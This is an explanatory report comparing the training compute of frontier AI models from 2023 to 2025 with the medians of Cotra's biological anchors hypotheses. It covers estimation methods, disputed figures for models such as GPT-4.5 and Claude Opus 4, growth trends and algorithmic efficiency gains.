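# Frontier AI training compute from 2023 to 2025 compared with the biological anchors estimates

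## What are the biological anchors hypotheses, and how much compute does each predict?

The biological anchors are six estimates of how much computation it would take to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world economy. Each starts from a biological quantity, such as the processing a human brain does in one second or the number of bytes in the human genome. Ajeya Cotra set them out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey in which the draft was the second most common source of people's views about when advanced AI would arrive, after their own reasoning.

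The estimates range from about 10^28 to about 10^41 arithmetic operations. In 2020 nobody had trained a model with even a ten-thousandth of the lowest figure, so there was little to compare the estimates with. Developers have since trained far larger models, including GPT-4 in 2023, so a comparison is now possible.

This report measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication. During training, a model works through many examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on them. Training compute is the total FLOP used in that run, excluding earlier experiments and later use of the model. FLOP per second measures speed, which matters below because a brain has a speed too. Training totals are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's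 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The lowest of Cotra's medians is five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, higher.

"TAI" in the draft's title stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Filan, Cotra defined it more precisely as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. She deliberately left the software's internal design out of this definition, but her calculations needed something more concrete, so she assumed a single trained model that would cause this acceleration if people ran many copies of it everywhere. A virtual worker who could do any remote job as well and as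 cheaply as a person would be enough, and something a bit less capable might be too.

Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train such a model. That depends on how much compute the training would take, and on how fast compute gets cheaper and budgets grow. This section covers only the first question, which is much harder to answer and which forecasters in the 1990s mostly skipped. Cotra told Filan that writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky estimated the brain's computing power, looked up when a machine that powerful would cost about a thousand dollars, and expected human-level AI around that date. But a computer that could run a mind would still need the right program, so Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to find one.

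### The speed of a brain

Five of the six hypotheses use an estimate of how fast the human brain computes, and the evolution hypothesis applies the same method to much smaller nervous systems. Cotra took the central estimate, 10^15 FLOP per second, from a study by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. A synapse fires about once a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate counts each firing as 1 to 10 FLOP. Neurons might also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron would have to do over a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. Cotra put the uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude, and some critics reject comparing brains to computers in this way.

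Cotra estimated that an artificial model would have to run at 10^16 FLOP per second to match the brain, ten times her figure for the brain itself. She presents the factor of ten as a judgement based on two opposing considerations. Human engineers tend to do worse than natural selection, often by a couple of orders of magnitude. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye, takes more resources to make, and performs worse. But a transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which might reduce the requirement by one order of magnitude.

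She counts this in FLOP per subjective second, because a computer can run the same model faster or slower. A subjective second is the amount of experience a model processes that corresponds to one second of human experience. A person reads three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is three or four words of text, however long the computer takes to process them.

### Lifetime and evolution

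Two of the hypotheses go straight from biology to a training total without any assumption about the size of the model.

Under the lifetime hypothesis, training a transformative model resembles raising a child. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft-playing system.

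Cotra did not believe that 10^24 could be enough, even on the hypothesis's own terms, and moved the median up by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27. She calls the size of the shift somewhat arbitrary but gives three reasons for moving the median upwards. First, machine learning systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Second, babies may start with knowledge that evolution built in, for instance about faces or the behaviour of solid objects. Third, Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, found that human artefacts cost roughly three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, a larger gap than for running them, and growing a brain looks more like manufacture. Cotra also gave less probability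 to amounts of compute that companies could already afford, which raises the median to about 10^28.

She saw two ways the hypothesis could come true, though both seemed unlikely to her. A model thousands of times smaller than the brain could be enough, with feedback every few seconds, or researchers could find a way to make a brain-sized model learn from far less data than current models need.

The evolution hypothesis, at the other end of the range, predicts about 10^41 FLOP. It assumes that developers get no benefit from the learning machinery natural selection has already produced, and must repeat something like the whole search. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed a population of 10^21 creatures at any one time, each with the nervous system of a nematode, a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP per second. That makes 10^25 FLOP per second for the living world,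 and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. All seven billion humans together came to only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, and for most of the period there were hardly any humans.

At that rate, AlphaStar's entire training run corresponds to a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was better at its task than the first jellyfish-like animals would have been. Cotra took this as a sign that engineers can do far better than blind selection. Natural populations were also much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy measure of how well a brain works. She therefore treated 10^41 FLOP as close to a ceiling, with about a 90% chance that it would be enough.

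Others have disputed the evolution anchor's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. It covers only nervous systems, but evolution also needed an environment for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that account for the environment. Nuño Sempere's figures for simulating one range from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. Ege Erdil got 10^45 by dividing all the energy the Earth has received from the Sun by the minimum energy per operation that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that theoretical limit with the efficiency of real brains and bodies and got between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. A separate objection is that we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so a typical attempt may need up to a million times more compute. These disputes matter little to a comparison with actual models, because every total is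 far more compute than any developer could use to train one.

### The formula

The other four hypotheses use a formula. Cotra writes training compute as a product:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- *F* is the computation the model does in one subjective second, with a median of 10^16 FLOP.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. This is how much experience the model needs before one useful learning signal arrives, or, more exactly, how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse.
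- *P* is the number of parameters in the model.
- *K* and *α* are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier machine learning results. Together, *K* × *P*^*α* gives the number of learning signals, or data points, that a model with *P* parameters needs.

Multiplying *F* by *H* gives the compute for one data point, and the rest of the formula gives the number of data points. The central value of *α* is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. The larger model also does about ten times as much computation per subjective second, so training it takes about sixty times as much compute.

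Cotra's own worked example is a model that could pick up a new video game as quickly as a person. A person needs an hour or so to learn one, so *H* is 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and she set *K* at 1,700. The product is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP to the dollar. (The line of arithmetic in the draft has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the answer is the one that 3 × 10^9 gives.)

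### The three neural network hypotheses

Three of the hypotheses assume an ordinary model scaled up until it runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra estimated its parameter count from existing networks, which do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. To keep pace with human speech and reflexes, a model might have to produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. These ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra chose a median of 3 × 10^14, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain.

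The three hypotheses share all of this and differ only in *H*.

Training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon, and nobody knew the right value to within a factor of a billion. Cotra gave Filan examples of how long feedback can take. A language model gets feedback immediately after predicting the next word, so each prediction is one data point. A StarCraft program may have to play for ten minutes before the result is known. A student might spend an hour on a hard mathematics problem before checking the answer. An animal lives for years, and the only feedback evolution gets is whether it reproduced.

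Cotra argues for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model must learn efficiently. To speed up the economy tenfold, it would have to pick up unfamiliar jobs or fields of science about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method, which adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch of examples, learns far less efficiently than that and was not improving quickly. Developers might therefore have to train models to be good learners, a technique known as meta-learning. Comparing how well two models learn over months may require observing both for months. Evolution seems to have tuned animals for learning on about this timescale, one generation at a time.

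A horizon could also shrink in several ways. People can reward steps that look promising without waiting for the final result. Models can imitate experts. A long piece of reasoning may break up into short steps that a model can learn separately. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for general readers, gives the example of a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and can write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. Some long-range skills may also be so simple that a model can learn them from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about twenty, but it beat human players because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

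Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next timescale up, and so on to 32 years. The effective horizon is fifteen minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. According to Karnofsky, reviewers told her that this treatment of task length was the most contentious part of the analysis.

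Faced with this, she cut the range from one second to 32 years into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale and made a hypothesis of each:

- Short horizon: 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium horizon: 1,000 to 1,000,000 subjective seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long horizon: 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 subjective seconds (about 32 years), with a median of one year.

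The lower limit given here for the long horizon corrects an error in Cotra's draft, which gives 8.8 hours. That figure cannot be right, because it would make the category wider than the other two and lower its median to about two months. It is the median of the medium category and was probably put on the wrong line by mistake. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the limit as 10^6 seconds in its 2022 guide to the draft, a value that fits the other figures.

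Cotra reports medians of about 10^31 FLOP for the short horizon, 3 × 10^34 for the medium and 10^38 for the long. Multiplying the central values, with *K* at 1,700, gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38. Some difference is expected because the draft combines whole probability distributions, but the short-horizon figures differ by a factor of twenty, and the medians are uncertain by about that much. Epoch AI's guide gives 10^32 for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long.

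### The genome hypothesis

The remaining hypothesis bases the number of parameters on the human genome, which holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information. The reasoning is that evolution searched through genomes, which contain far less information than the brains that grow from them. A transformative model would therefore run at the usual 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but have only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters to learn. Learning signals would be rare, as they were for evolution, so Cotra set the horizon between one and 32 subjective years, with an average of about five. Each data point takes a lot of compute at that horizon, but a model with so few parameters needs few data points. At one data point per parameter, the total is a little over 10^33 FLOP. Cotra's median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which falls between the medians for the short and medium horizons.

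Read literally, the genome anchor describes a network unlike any that exists. Each parameter would do millions of operations a second, while those in ordinary networks do between a fraction of one and a thousand. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network in a few years. She noted that mice have genomes about the same size as ours. If genome size set the cost, a model that learned new games as a person does would have been affordable in 2020 for a few million dollars, and nobody had built one. She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary network and the genome only indicates how little of its training has to involve long horizons.

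### The medians and how much to trust them

| Hypothesis | What it starts from | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
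| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution hypothesis allows | – | 10% |

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run using the lifetime anchor's median compute would have cost $100 billion in 2020. One using the short-horizon median would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year. Dollar figures for the larger medians are too high to be meaningful.

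Each weight is Cotra's probability that the true compute requirement falls where that hypothesis predicts. She considered the long horizon the naive default, since it uses ordinary networks and assumes no clever shortcuts, and gave an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work. The medium horizon got the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to partly succeed. She based the short horizon's weight on several researchers' opinion that learning to predict what comes next would take most of the training compute. Lifetime got 5%, mainly because machines need so many more examples than people do. The weights put 35% on hypotheses requiring less compute than the medium horizon and 35% on those requiring more, so her overall estimate centred on roughly 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP, more than ten orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute.

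Cotra set these weights by personal judgement, not calculation. She told Filan that they were the "most subjective and fraught" part of the exercise and that almost all the criticism she received was about them. Some readers thought the lifetime hypothesis was right, and others thought transformative AI would need as much compute as evolution. When she tried giving every hypothesis the same weight, the chance of transformative AI within thirty years hardly changed, but the chance within five or ten years changed a good deal. This makes it harder to test the model against the years just after 2020, because the near-term forecast depends most on her judgement. Epoch AI's guide gives slightly different weights, 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long.

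The medians can look more precise than they are, because each is the middle of a very wide band. Cotra used a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude for the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, and the neural network bands are roughly as wide. The genome band is narrower, since there is little doubt about how many bytes a genome holds. The lifetime band has a long tail towards higher compute, and the evolution band has one towards lower compute. Cotra draws the bands as curves and gives their medians in the text but does not tabulate percentiles, so any statement about where a band begins or ends is approximate.

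If each band extends five orders of magnitude on either side of its central estimate, the lifetime band runs from about 10^23 to 10^33 FLOP, the short-horizon band from 10^26 to 10^36, and the medium-horizon band from about 3 × 10^29 to 3 × 10^39. The bands overlap so much that a requirement of 10^30 FLOP would be consistent with all three hypotheses. Even the exact training compute of a transformative model might therefore not settle which hypothesis was right.

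Cotra says she means the hypotheses broadly. If a training run succeeds with an amount of compute well inside the range a hypothesis predicts, she counts that hypothesis as correct, whatever the training method. For example, she would count the lifetime hypothesis as correct if a training run succeeded with 10^28 FLOP, even if the model learned very differently from a child.

Each band is also an estimate of the least compute researchers would need to train a transformative model, given a few years of effort and all the necessary data and training environments. Using that much compute on the wrong data or a badly designed task may not produce a transformative model.

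Every band gives the compute required with 2020 algorithms, meaning the architectures and training methods available when Cotra wrote. She expected the requirement to fall as methods improved. A 2025 model trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore belongs above 10^26 on her scale, because making an equally good model with 2020 methods would have taken more compute. This higher figure is the model's 2020-equivalent compute, its actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020.

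## How much compute did frontier models use from 2023 to 2025, and how well is it known?

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The largest known training run of the next two years, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the best models released between the two used less than 10^26 FLOP. These totals are not adjusted for better algorithms.

Nearly all training compute figures for frontier models are outsiders' estimates, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision, and none of those was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For eight of the models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure.

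### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most reliable method needs only the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens in its training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running total, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore roughly:

**training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens**

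Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure on Epoch AI's list. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula must use the number of parameters used per token, which is harder to find out than the total.

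OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the hardware and the length of the run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them at full speed would do about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies that the chips averaged about a third of full speed.

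Outsiders usually have to guess this fraction, which engineers call utilisation. They may also have to guess the number format, which matters because many chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

When there is too little information for either method, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

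To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Estimates from test scores are also biased upward when the curve is based on older models, because better algorithms let a newer model reach the same score with less compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It chose not to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or to reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation while answering.

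The method also relies on the assumption that capability rises regularly with compute, so using its results as evidence of how capable a model is at a given level of compute would be circular.

### Estimates for the main models

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Basis | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and test scores | Low-precision |
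| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | High-precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, duration and company statements | High-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1 to 6 × 10^26 | Hardware and duration | Conflicting estimates, see below |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, probably too high | Comparison with other Claude models | Speculative |
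| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's summary of its data | No rating |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | Rough guess, see below | No rating |

The figure for GPT-5 is the weakest in the table because the arguments for it don't depend on any detail of how OpenAI trained the model. It is about equal to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP plus 30% for later training, which is the top of the range that Epoch AI allows for OpenAI's first reasoning models. It also fits Epoch AI's observation in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

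Errors of this size matter less in this comparison than they would elsewhere, because a fivefold error moves a model by only 0.7 orders of magnitude, while the lifetime band alone is about ten orders of magnitude wide. Such errors matter most for a model close to one of the medians, but the nearest median, at 10^28, is twenty times Grok 4's compute.

### The conflicting estimates for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the model's test scores. That would be about three times GPT-4's compute and a seventh of Grok 3's.

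The hardware suggests a much larger run. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The estimate drew partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the low figures give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high figures give 5.7 × 10^26. The logarithmic midpoint is about 2.7 × 10^26, four times the estimate from test scores.

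The higher range for GPT-4.5 is more believable. Epoch AI said in the spending study that it had better evidence about the model's cluster and training time than about its total FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5's to be slightly lower. At a typical $2 per H100-hour and the same 40% utilisation, $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, while 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $90 million. The same article uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's main training stage, which would buy 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has therefore in effect moved to a figure above 10^26 FLOP.

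Even the mid-2025 list is slightly inconsistent. Its note on Claude Opus 4 classes both GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 as "next-generation" models by compute.

A fourfold error is large for the test-score method but within its 90% interval. One likely cause is that the S-shaped curve relating compute to benchmark scores flattens near the top, so a small difference between high scores corresponds to a large difference in compute.

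### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Every earlier numbered GPT model had used more compute than the one before. The exception is easier to explain if training is divided into two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

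Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI estimates from limited data that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the factor varies by benchmark.

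Pretraining losses that OpenAI published for its models in November 2026 support this account. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, so lower is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these losses alongside scores on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. OpenAI therefore gained more from post-training a smaller model than from pretraining a bigger one.

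Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran out of time to do both and post-train a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a larger model, and it needs tasks and data that take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered. These are an outside group's inferences, and OpenAI's reasons may have been different.

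### What the totals leave out

A model's training compute should include reinforcement learning, but published estimates do not always count it, and those that cover only pretraining will be a little low. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a model and its post-trained versions as a single entry, so it counts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 together with DeepSeek-V3, its base model.

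Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for early reasoning models (o1, o3 and their smaller versions) took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began at 1% of pretraining compute would reach 100% after eight months. This potential growth makes estimates for models from late 2025 onwards less certain.

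Research experiments are a much larger omission. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The final run for GPT-4.5 accounted for between $130 million and $1.2 billion of that, depending on the assumptions about chips, duration and price. The rest went to experiments, other models and runs that never led to a release. OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run took less.

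For a comparison with the biological anchors, leaving the experiments out is correct, since Cotra's bands also describe a single training run.

It is less clear how to count compute when one model helps to train another. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and the smaller model's total then leaves out some of the compute behind it. Epoch AI raises the problem without proposing a rule. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

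### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He said public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish made the same point on social media and said that many of the models had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

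The statement casts doubt on the figure for Claude Opus 4, although it covers models from 2026 and so does not directly correct anything in the table. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and that Opus 4 was larger still. This gave a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, and Epoch AI entered 1.5 × 10^26. If most of Anthropic's later and stronger models took less than 10^26 FLOP, the lower half of that range looks more likely. This isn't certain, because a stronger model can take less compute than an older, weaker one, as GPT-5 did.

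At least one independent forecaster, Vladimir Nesov, has revised his estimate. In a reply to backslashN, he wrote that he had put the pretraining of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly because he assumed that Anthropic used 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, a smaller model, less data and about half the hardware time he had assumed. He also notes that "most" allows exceptions, and suspects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did exceed 10^26 FLOP.

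The estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4 and the Grok models are unaffected, because they do not depend on guesses about how efficiently Anthropic works. The GPT-4o estimate could be too high for a similar reason, since Epoch AI inferred it from test scores. The table's figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is towards the top of the range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 that Epoch AI used for GPT-4o in the spending study.

Anthropic has a stake in this subject, but it probably has no reason to understate its compute. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for safety obligations. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more models, including Anthropic's own. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data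 and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

### Growth since 2022

In 2022 Epoch AI projected the compute of future training runs from past trends and compared the results with Cotra's medians. It assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep doubling every six months for between 8 and 18 years, and then grow only as fast as hardware improved. For 2025 it projected 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 8 × 10^25, with an interval from 10^25.33 to 10^26.14.

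The largest runs exceeded this projection. GPT-4 had already reached the bottom of the 2025 interval in March 2023. Grok 3 and Grok 4 used about six times the compute in the central projection and more than three times the top of the interval, and GPT-4.5 probably exceeded the top too. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at roughly 5 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, fall inside the interval, but the projection was for the largest model of the year, not the best one. The interval was narrow because it covered only uncertainty about the growth rate and the date of the slowdown, not the possibility that one company would spend far more than its competitors. Epoch AI had also warned that it was extrapolating past trends and did not expect the results to be especially good predictions.

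Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Its May 2025 report on compute thresholds used 4.6x a year. The 2022 projection had compute doubling every six months, or 4x a year.

These rates differ mainly because they cover different models and years. The 2022 figure is a trend through important models from every branch of machine learning since about 2010, while the figure of five covers only the leading language models since 2020. The rate also depends on the start and end points chosen. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose by a factor of 24 in a little over two years, or just under fourfold a year. Over five years, fourfold and fivefold annual growth differ by a factor of three, which is no larger than the error in many individual estimates.

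Training compute grew far more slowly among the best-performing models. If they used less than three times GPT-4's compute two and a half years after its release, their compute grew by at most about 1.5 times a year. The companies with the largest training runs often did not have the best models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was one of Meta's largest models but did not clearly beat competitors that had used less compute.

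By the end of 2025, the hardware would have allowed larger training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how much the largest site could do in a month. Twenty runs like GPT-4's total 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could have repeated Grok 4's training in about five weeks. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. He said it "would be pretty irresponsible" for the company to tie up that much of its hardware for months.

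## How much have better algorithms reduced the compute needed?

Converting a model's training compute to a 2020 equivalent requires estimating how much algorithmic efficiency has improved since 2020. Researchers usually express this improvement as an annual rate. If efficiency triples each year, matching a given model's performance takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth as much after two.

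The assumed rate of improvement matters a great deal because it compounds. Over the five years from 2020 to 2025, a twofold improvement each year reduces the compute needed by a factor of 32, a threefold improvement by 243 and a tenfold improvement by 100,000. Cotra assumed less than 1.5-fold a year. Most later estimates for language models fall between twofold and twentyfold a year, with very wide error bars.

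### Cotra's halving times

For each hypothesis, Cotra estimated how long the compute requirement would take to halve and how far it could fall by 2100.

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Largest possible gain by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2× | 2.7× | 100× |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 1.3× | 3.2× | 100× |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.3× | 3.2× | 1,000× |
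| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4× | 5.7× | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 1.4× | 5.7× | 10,000× |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4× | 5.7× | 100,000× |

The annual and five-year gains follow from her halving times. On these assumptions, no hypothesis gains even one order of magnitude by 2025.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the earliest. The 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over the period, the compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year. The paper also reported that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Paul Christiano told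 Cotra that an older survey of six fields by Katja Grace was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

Cotra then assumed slower rates than these, for reasons quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, so large groups of researchers could work directly on improving it. Nobody could do that for a transformative model, because nobody had trained one, so progress would have to come as a by-product of work on other tasks. Halving the total compute requirement might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and that she expected many readers to change her numbers.

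Her rates turned out to be much too slow for language models. Astral Codex Ten compares the gain of about 30% a year that she assumed with a measured gain of about 200%, or threefold. Using Hernandez and Brown's 1.7-fold annual gain without slowing it would have closed about a third of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the gap came from relying on image recognition, where, according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had already found the easy improvements.

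But Cotra's worry about narrow benchmarks also applies to the newer measurements. They all use test scores or how well a model predicts text, and developers work hard to improve both.

### Measurements on language models

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to results from hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, relating performance to the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, falling about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade.

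At threefold a year, the compute needed would fall 100-fold in a little over four years. Cotra capped the reduction at 100-fold for the rest of the century under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses.

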